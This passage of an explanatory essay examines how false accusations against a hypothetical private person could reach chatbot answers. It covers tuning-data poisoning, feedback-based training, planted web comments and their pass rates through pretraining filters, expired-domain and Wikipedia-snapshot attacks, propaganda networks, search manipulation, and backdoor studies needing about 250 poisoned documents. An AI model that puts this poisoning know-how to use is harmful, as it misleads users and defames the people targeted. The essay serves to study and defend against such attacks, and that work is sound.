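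The share of negative answers about Biden rose with model size, from 33% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion, when the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to each model. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

Yan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI was an easier topic to attack than abortion because pretraining data contained less text about it. If so, a surveyor who appears on a dozen web pages would be easier still. But their attack changed the tone of answers without planting a specific fact. In one sample answer, the poisoned model accurately listed Biden's proposals on gun violence and then added that many critics thought he hadn't done enough. A model can learn to add a critical sentence like that to almost any answer about a politician, so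 this doesn't establish that 52 examples would teach it that a named person has a criminal conviction.

The researchers' best defence was to have ChatGPT score each training example for accuracy and discard those with low scores. This cut the poisoning rate for the negative Biden attack from 1% to 0.15% and brought the model's answers roughly back to those of a model trained on clean data. By the reported rates, about 14 of the 520 slanted examples remained. But the filter removed more than 80% of the dataset, reducing it from 52,002 examples to 9,170.

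The filter worked less well on some other subjects. After filtering, poisoned examples from the negative abortion attack still made up 0.7% of the data. In an attack that made answers about Biden more positive, the poisoned share rose slightly, to 1.14%, because the filter removed clean examples at a higher rate than poisoned ones. The filter relies on the slanted answer looking like a poor response to the request. A judge with no information about Orrel might rate a plain, well-written answer about her supposed conviction as good.

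Adding clean material on the same subject also helped. When slanted examples made up 0.5% of the data, increasing the clean examples about Biden from none to 1% reduced negative answers from 44.5% to 13%. A developer could do this for a president, but hardly for every little-known person. Asking the trained 7-billion-parameter model to avoid bias barely changed the sentiment of its answers.

Later work has mostly made filtering look harder. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes another attempt to steer sentiment through all 52,000 Alpaca examples, this time while also training the model to be concise. It reports that this kind of poisoning can survive defences applied to the data. The tests included unrealistically strong filters. In a dataset favouring the United Kingdom, the examples that a filter removed included a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, which has no obvious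 connection with the country.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluates three programs that look for unusual text. The programs had to find 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones, and most set-ups found none. The attack behind these examples was meant to extract private training data, so they may differ from an accusation against Orrel. Neither attack was designed to plant a false statement about a person.

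### Implied feedback

Users also tell a chatbot what they think of its answers through their follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again while giving some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% were praise. Such messages are attractive to developers because they are abundant, whereas most users never click a rating button.

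Researchers have tried several ways of turning these reactions into training data. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports tests of signals such as whether users replied and how much they wrote. Rewarding answers that got any reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people tend to reply when provoked. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's latest message is positive or negative, using clues such as "no", "don't" and "undo".

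In methods like these, the user's words provide only a label, and training changes the probability of the chatbot's words. If the chatbot says that Orrel has no convictions and the user types "no, that's wrong", the label counts against the truthful answer but doesn't supply the accusation as a replacement.

The labels are also unreliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, marked every user turn after the first in 109 real conversations for feedback and tested whether GPT-4o-mini could find it. With their improved prompt, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none. Requests followed by praise were also slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. A developer who treats praise as a sign of quality would therefore reward some bad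 answers even without a campaign.

Kleine Buening and colleagues introduced a method that gives the user's follow-up more influence. After a user reacts to an answer, the program shows the model the original request again, together with the follow-up, and tells it to use the follow-up as guidance. It then compares two probabilities for each token in the original answer:

A = log(p(token | request and follow-up) ÷ p(token | request))

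Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer. Training makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose the chatbot gave the word "no" a probability of 0.8 when it wrote that Orrel has no convictions. With the user's false correction added to the context, the probability falls to 0.2. A is then log(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or about −1.4, so training makes "no" less likely.

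The model is never trained to predict the user's message, but the message affects what it learns. In practice, the researchers updated only on tokens that appeared in the logged answer. That can weaken a denial, but it doesn't directly train the model to write an accusation that was missing from the answer. The full version of their objective compares probabilities for every possible next token, so if a user's false correction makes "a conviction" likely, training would make the model more likely to write those words even though the chatbot never wrote them.

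This could be an exception to the rule that the attacker must get the chatbot to say the claim. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test it with a planted falsehood, but they cite research in which related methods moved factual information from a prompt into a model's weights. The danger depends on how easily the user's correction changes the model's answer. If the model still treats the accusation as doubtful after the correction, the two probabilities stay close together and training has little effect.

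Training on 14,000 real conversations, containing about 50,000 exchanges, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 49.3% to 51.9% and improved its results on other tests. These conversations came from a subset selected for feedback, but a random sample of WildChat still raised the AlpacaEval score slightly, to 50.7%. Unrelated follow-ups produced almost no change, so developers have less need to remove them.

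But a false correction is relevant to the answer and would not disappear in the same way. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest adding principles to the prompt that tell the model how to interpret feedback. For Orrel, a sensible principle would be to ignore a user's unsupported claims about other people.

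### Letting a model rewrite the conversation

A developer can also have a model write a new answer based on the user's reaction, which can turn the user's accusation into the model's own words. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, prompted a model to revise answers that had dissatisfied WildChat users, then used DPO to make the revised answer more likely than the original. If a user falsely wrote that Orrel had a conviction and the model repeated the claim in its revision, DPO would favor the accusation over the original, truthful answer. The attacker would not need anyone to rate either answer.

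The researchers found that filtering was essential. They kept a revision only if a reward model scored it above the original, and they also applied a general quality filter. In an evaluation based on real users' conversations, the model gained 23.4 percentage points with filtering and 2.5 without it. The unfiltered data contained poor requests and harmful or contradictory feedback.

The reward model used a summary of each user's preferences, so a revision could score well because it suited that user. This is reasonable for tone or length but offers little protection against false claims about other people. If a user wants the chatbot to accept a false accusation, a revision that does so might look like an improvement.

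Jin and colleagues also found that data from 1,268 users produced better results than the same amount of data from 10 users. Developers therefore have a practical reason to limit how much data any one person contributes, which would also hinder a lone attacker. A coordinated campaign with many accounts could get around such a limit more easily.

The rewriting model doesn't need the user's complaint. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers either from the original answer and the user's feedback or from the original request alone, and compared the results. A false correction typed after the request can't affect an answer written from the request alone.

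Models trained on requests that had drawn negative feedback did better on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests, when that feedback was ignored in writing the training answers. With WildChat data, one model scored 51.7 when trained on answers written from the request alone and 31.8 when the model rewriting the answers also used the feedback. On an easier benchmark, using the feedback gave the better score. Ignoring follow-ups would protect Orrel from false corrections and might also improve the model on harder tasks, but it would discard some useful complaints. It wouldn't help if the accusation was already in the original request.

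### What models retain from tuning

Even if the chatbot never repeats the accusation, a model trained on the log might memorize details from the user's messages, meaning that it can reproduce particular text from them. The model could then complete a sentence from the log without being likely to accuse Orrel in an ordinary answer.

The closest evidence comes from financial and medical documents rather than chats. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied names that appeared in a model's input documents but not in the answers it had to give. They tested memorization by showing the model the 50 tokens before a name and checking whether it supplied the name. On synthetic financial documents, a 1-billion-parameter model did so 10% of the time before fine-tuning and 11.3% afterwards.

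On real hospital discharge summaries, the same model supplied only one correct name both before and after tuning. When the researchers also gave it the name's first letter, successful completions rose from 25 to 91 in one run, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Completions averaged about 46 over five runs. The models had gone through the data at least ten times, which should have made memorization easier. Tuning therefore helped recover names in some tests, but often only a little.

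These results don't show how well loss masking works. The names were absent from the required answers, but the training program may still have included the input text in the loss. The researchers also didn't test whether the model had learned anything about the people named.

Repetition also predicted memorization poorly. How often a name appeared in the discharge summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made the adjustments to the model about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more. If the same is true of chats, typing Orrel's name repeatedly might achieve little.

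Szep and colleagues cite earlier research in which models memorized more text when tuned to generate long responses, including in chats, than when tuned to classify documents. But in their own results, the financial classification task produced the most memorization of names. Chats may well behave differently from either medical or financial records.

Further training can also make information that seems to have disappeared easier to recover. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models people's email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron, then trained the models on unrelated text until the addresses were harder to recover. Tuning the models further on their own answers increased recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had been trained on the addresses but did not rise in a matching model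 that hadn't.

So a developer who tests a model once and finds no accusation against Orrel can't be certain that later tuning won't bring it back. But email addresses often follow a pattern based on the person's name, and recovery was much weaker for random pairings. Nothing about the name Tamsin Orrel suggests fraud, so an accusation may be harder to revive than an email address.

### What developers disclose

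Under Google's policy, human reviewers suggest better answers, which is a public example of a developer rewriting chats for training. A reviewer can leave out an unverified accusation, though Google doesn't disclose how reviewers treat claims about private people. The Meta study used public conversations with ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that Meta uses the same method on its own users' chats.

OpenAI and Google don't disclose the stage of training at which they use chats, so outsiders don't know whether the model is trained to predict users' words, or whether a reply such as "no, that's wrong" counts as feedback. Orrel therefore can't tell whether a model could learn an accusation directly from someone else's chat, or only if a chatbot repeated it.

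## Web pages, comments and coordinated campaigns

An accusation posted on the web can enter a model's training data without a chatbot repeating it, but a developer has to keep the text for pretraining. Suppose Orrel's enemy claims in a comment under a news article that she has a fraud conviction. A crawler has to save the page, a program has to extract the comment from the page's code, and the developer's filters have to let the comment through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often all three steps would happen.

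### From a comment to a training set

Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with their own short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. The program that turns a page's code into plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%.

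Graf and colleagues combined this rate with a target of 250 documents, the number Souly and colleagues had used to plant a backdoor. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives roughly 190,000 attempts.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 1,338 |
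| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

An attacker would have to post only about 6,500 comments, because nearly all of the 190,000 pages have no comments and the attacker would skip them. That is a lot of typing for one person but little work for a program.

A page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In the study's count of comment software, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages (23%) let people post without an account. Spam protection would also block some comments, but saved copies of the pages don't show how many.

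The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments, which passed 5.5% of the time. One planted comment, which claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, passed the quality filter. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments, including false and damaging claims about public figures, over several rounds to help them pass the filters. The revisions did not improve pass rates significantly, as expected if a comment's wording has little effect on the page's score.

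Some developers have another model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether this removes poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters. A claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 pages. Random characters meant to make a model produce gibberish survived in only 1.2%, and a backdoor's trigger word in 6.7%. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it keeps an accusation but drops random characters, which have none. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, the attacker would need about 290,000 attempts instead of 190,000, so rewriting would do much more to stop backdoors than to protect Orrel.

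Anyone can pay to place an advertisement on thousands of sites, but this route failed because ad networks usually insert advertisements with a script after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves the page's code without running scripts. Of more than a million ad slots that Graf and colleagues examined, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder, and none held a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs scripts, about three quarters of the slots filled with a separate embedded page, whose text the browser hides from the page around it. In the few slots where words appeared directly, advertisers had written none of them.

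### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with short passages that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then instruction-tuned each model on clean examples.

The forced-choice test compared the probabilities of two statements that were identical except for swapped company names, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison moved each model towards the attacker's company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

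| Model size | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the largest model's preference for the attacker's company rose by 11.2 points, from 52.5% to 63.7%. After instruction tuning, the difference was 2.3 points, or 2.6 points with a hundred times as much poison. The small remaining effect therefore barely depended on the amount of poison, and it may be partly noise because the test had only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies.

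The passages also came in three formats: a chat, text with "Q" and "A" labels, and text with no labels, which looks most like an ordinary comment. Without labels, a 0.1% dose moved the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 points afterwards. This is good for Orrel if tuning removed the preference rather than just hiding it. But Li and colleagues found that further tuning made forgotten email addresses easier to recover, which is a reason for caution.

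The results before tuning also give some evidence on whether the number of poisoned tokens or the poisoning rate matters more. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more poisoned text at the same rate. The 65-million-parameter model received about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01% and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model received about 284,000 at 0.001% and shifted by 11.1. The similar shifts, despite a tenfold difference in rate, are consistent with the number of poisoned tokens mattering more, but the models also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

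The study's training experiments don't quite match its estimate of what gets into the data. At the lowest rate, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length the researchers used to test the filters. By their estimate, getting that many into a training set would take more than 7 million attempts. They didn't train a model on only 250 comments.

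They also did not test claims about people or open-ended answers. A preference for Boeing over Airbus is an opinion about two companies that have been written about extensively, while Orrel's enemy wants the model to accuse a little-known person of a specific crime.

The 0.13% estimate has its own weaknesses. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers posted nothing on real websites. They only checked, on their own installations of comment software, that comments would reach the extracted text. They also used a single, openly published set of filters. Commercial developers have their own crawlers and filters, so the true figure for any of them could be much higher or lower. Graf and colleagues expect poisoning to be easier in languages with less text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share.

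### Keeping comments out

Graf and colleagues propose that developers treat comments differently from the article they appear under. The text extractor could drop comments or send them through stricter filters. This would deal with an accusation against Orrel posted under a travel article, but it would also lose some useful discussion. It wouldn't remove a forum post or a whole web page about her supposed conviction, because the accusation is the main text in those cases.

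Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat new comments as riskier. Most new comments are honest, so developers would need stronger grounds for suspicion, such as the same claim about Orrel appearing on hundreds of unrelated pages in one month.

Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast one visitor can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. In the study, 85% of pages with comments ran on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could reach a large part of the web. The researchers suggested these measures but did not test them, and none of the measures checks whether a claim is true.

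### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

A few years earlier, it was unclear whether an outsider could deliberately get anything into a large training set. Hundreds of papers had simply assumed that the attacker could alter the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two fairly reliable ways to do so in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

One attack exploited the fact that large image datasets often store only each picture's web address and caption, leaving users to download the pictures later. If the domain hosting a picture expires, anyone can buy the domain and serve a different picture. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets, each with hundreds of millions of images.

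The researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and recorded who requested any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset, and trained an image model on the altered dataset. The model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time.

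Their other attack concerned Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which the site makes on a published schedule. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But an edit made just before a snapshot would stay in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page.

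Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs that anyone had used expired domains in this way and found none. They also notified the maintainers of all ten datasets in the study. Six adopted the recommended check, in which the dataset includes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. The researchers added support for the check to the most popular download program. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended taking snapshots of articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to revert them.

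Wikipedia has also become a much smaller part of training data. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Orrel will probably never have a Wikipedia article, so this attack mostly threatens people more prominent than she is. A comment can be about anyone, and its author doesn't need to know which pages a developer will collect.

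### The Pravda network

The most widely discussed real campaign is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish huge numbers of articles. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) carried the news first and described the network's aim as influencing chatbots rather than persuading readers directly. People now call this tactic "LLM grooming". The term has caused a good deal of confusion because it covers both getting text into training data and getting it into the search results that a chatbot reads.

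Later tests produced very different figures. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site, and only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it.

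They attributed the remaining citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources have barely covered. Nearly all the citations came in answers to prompts about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. A chatbot that searches for such a detail finds the Pravda page because little else covers it.

This explanation is less reassuring for Orrel, a surveyor with a dozen web pages and no news coverage, than for a head of state. Orrel's name is a data void, at least on the subject of criminal convictions. Grooming and data voids also stop being separate explanations if somebody fills a void on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that people can create voids artificially.

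The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows how bad the results can be when every question concerns a data void. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of them. Many of those answers included a warning or a rebuttal. The published rates imply that Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral gave answers ranging from finding no evidence that it had to stating it as fact.

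Chatbots did much better on false stories that fact-checkers had already documented. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that popular chatbots mostly debunked such stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test's 30 questions came from Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives that had first appeared within the previous nine months, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). By contrast, probably nobody has published a fact-check about Orrel.

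The largest audit points to search as the main cause. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations, far behind openly Russian state media and institutions. The share didn't rise before the election, so the paper attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

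The Latvian study also found that the assistants cited these sources most often on well-documented topics, which data voids can't explain. The two findings are compatible, because the study counted citations and the answers were generally factual. An assistant may cite Russian state media on a well-covered subject while getting the facts right, and may repeat a falsehood only when it finds no better source.

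A report by the think tank Demos tested five models on material from a sanctioned Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to Miller's *AI Manipulation*, 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the operation's aim. Euronews also reported the findings in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots sometimes play along with leading questions about invented stories, but disputes that Russia built the sites to rig AI answers. The objection has some merit, since chatbots could cite a site in the same way if it was written to deceive people. Links in an answer are evidence that the chatbot searched the web, and they reveal little about what the model learned in training.

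### Is the propaganda in the training data?

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up about 0.002% of it before any filtering.

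It is unknown whether models have learned anything from these pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that had not been tuned as a chatbot, by giving it the first sentence of an article to see whether it would complete the rest. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material.

The same test worked on an older article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. This is good evidence that a published falsehood reached a model through training. But DFRLab didn't report whether the model would repeat the story when asked an ordinary question about Ukraine.

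Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms, built many of its pages so that the text appears only after a script runs. As with advertisements, Common Crawl saved those pages without the articles. Press releases on Glassbridge sites didn't depend on scripts, and the model could complete one of them almost exactly. It also recalled phone numbers and web addresses from company announcements, so a model can retain details about a fairly obscure subject from its training data.

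This evidence is too weak to support DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". DFRLab's own results for Doppelgänger show that pages in the archive may never affect a model. Wikipedia may be a more effective route because developers value it highly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites.

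Some larger counts are unreliable. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found nearly 2 million Pravda-related documents in Common Crawl for 2024 alone. But the count begins in 2013, and about two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, languages in which long-established newspapers use the name Pravda. Much of the count may be ordinary journalism. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

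The best evidence that coordinated text has changed commercial models through training comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an open training set with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

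Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from this material 3% to 10% of the time. To test the effect on answers, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

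Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain a commercial model, so they compared its answers in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The researchers concede that no single result is decisive, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. The state wrote the articles for Chinese readers, and the models picked up their slant as a side effect. The change was in the tone of answers about a government, and it came after the state had produced text on a scale that no private enemy of Orrel could match.

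### Journalists who changed their own answers

Two journalists have shown how easily a person can change what chatbots tell others about them. In 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote that several chatbots gave unflattering answers about him. He suspected the cause was the heavy coverage of his 2023 conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told him it loved him. He added flattering text to his website in white on a white background, so that programs would read it but people wouldn't see it. Within days some chatbots gave warmer answers.

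Live search probably explains the change, because developers don't retrain their models that quickly. The original hostility could well have come from training, since so many articles discussed the episode. If so, a model can pick up a bad impression of a named person without anyone planting it.

Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, ran a simpler experiment in 2026. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the article's claims within 24 hours. A second article, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, led Google's AI summary to include invented officers.

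A day is too short for pretraining, so the claim again came through live search. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* compares the method to search-engine optimisation and notes that few people had been searching for the topic, which made it a data void.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with her own article and failed. Germain thinks he won because more pages mentioned his claim, including a BBC article where he explained that it was false. If he is right, a page where Orrel denies a conviction could help a search tool find the accusation, so she would have to word the denial carefully.

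For Orrel, live search is the more immediate danger. One page on an obscure website might get the accusation into a chatbot's answer within a day, whereas an attack through pretraining might take thousands of comments and several months.

Blocking known bad sites may not be enough to stop a model from agreeing with false claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But the model agreed with the false claim in 10 answers without the list and 13 with it. Although the sample is too small to show a real increase, the result suggests that other pages carried the same claims.

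### Chats that users make public

ChatGPT and several other chatbots let a user publish a conversation as a web page and share the link. In 2025, some shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results, and OpenAI removed the option that made them discoverable.

A shared chat can end up in training data even if the user has opted out of training on private conversations. If Orrel's enemy publishes a chat full of accusations, any crawler that reaches the page may collect it as ordinary web text. A search tool could also find the page and present it as a source.

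Whether a crawler can read the conversation depends on how the chatbot company builds the page. If the text appears only after a script runs, Common Crawl would save the page without the text, as it did with Glassbridge. No published case seems to show a shared chat changing another user's answers, through either training or search.

Taking down the link removes the page but not copies that a developer has already collected. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that a model may keep giving out personal information after the person has withdrawn it from the web. Orrel couldn't even take down the link, because the shared page belongs to somebody else's account.

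### False claims about named people

Campaigns have already put false accusations about real people into AI answers. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November, links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. The tools did so within two weeks of the video's appearance, which strongly suggests that they found the falsehoods through live search.

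AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false information in the hope that AI companies will collect it. The article says DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The group wants to spoil training data, but its false claim reached a tool that summarises search results, so the episode isn't evidence that the claim entered any model's weights.

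Nobody appears to have proved that a model repeated a false claim about a named person because someone had planted it in the training data. Proving it would mean getting the model to repeat the claim with search and memory turned off, finding the planted text in its training data, and showing that the text caused the answer and that its author meant to deceive. The developers of the most popular chatbots don't publish their training data, so an outsider could rarely find the text there. An attack on someone as obscure as Orrel could therefore have already succeeded without anyone being able to prove it.

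## How many false documents it takes

If false posts about Orrel reach a pretraining set, their effect may depend on how many there are, what share of the data they make up, or what else the data contains about her. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the effect depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. In their main experiment, 250 documents changed the behaviour of every model, including models trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest one. But those documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from teaching them a false claim about a person.

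### 250 documents

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and trained every combination three times, making 72 models in all.

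The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50, enough to visibly degrade the text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, and by the end of training the increase was above 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoning rate was

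250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the usual 12 billion training tokens. The rate differed by a factor of about 22, but the result was much the same.

In a 10-trillion-token training set, 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000004%. That set is 38 times the size of the largest one in the experiment, so applying the result to a current commercial model is an extrapolation.

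Model size and data mostly grew together in these runs. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the false documents. But the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models gave similar results when trained on half and on double the data, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

Souly and colleagues also trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of these examples when they were packed more densely into each batch, the group of texts used for a single adjustment of the weights. They suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments. A few hundred posts scattered through a real pretraining set would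 nearly all fall into different batches, which would help the attacker.

The number of examples also dominated in instruction tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests if they contained a trigger, and fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. A 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000, according to this formula. Other formulas might fit the same results, so the slow growth of k matters more than the exact figures.

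### Why the count varies

Even for one backdoor in one model, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German at several learning rates. At the highest rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. At a sixteenth of that rate, it took 90 examples to reach the same level. An attacker doesn't know what learning rate a developer will use.

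*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a similar backdoor triggered by a person's name. The model should answer Michael in German without changing its other answers. With 100,000 clean examples in the tuning data, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. That is several times as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for nearly the same behaviour, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

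In the same paper, the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters did not always hold for a smaller attack. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example each. With 1,500, dilution had little effect, and the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples and about one poisoned example in every two batches.

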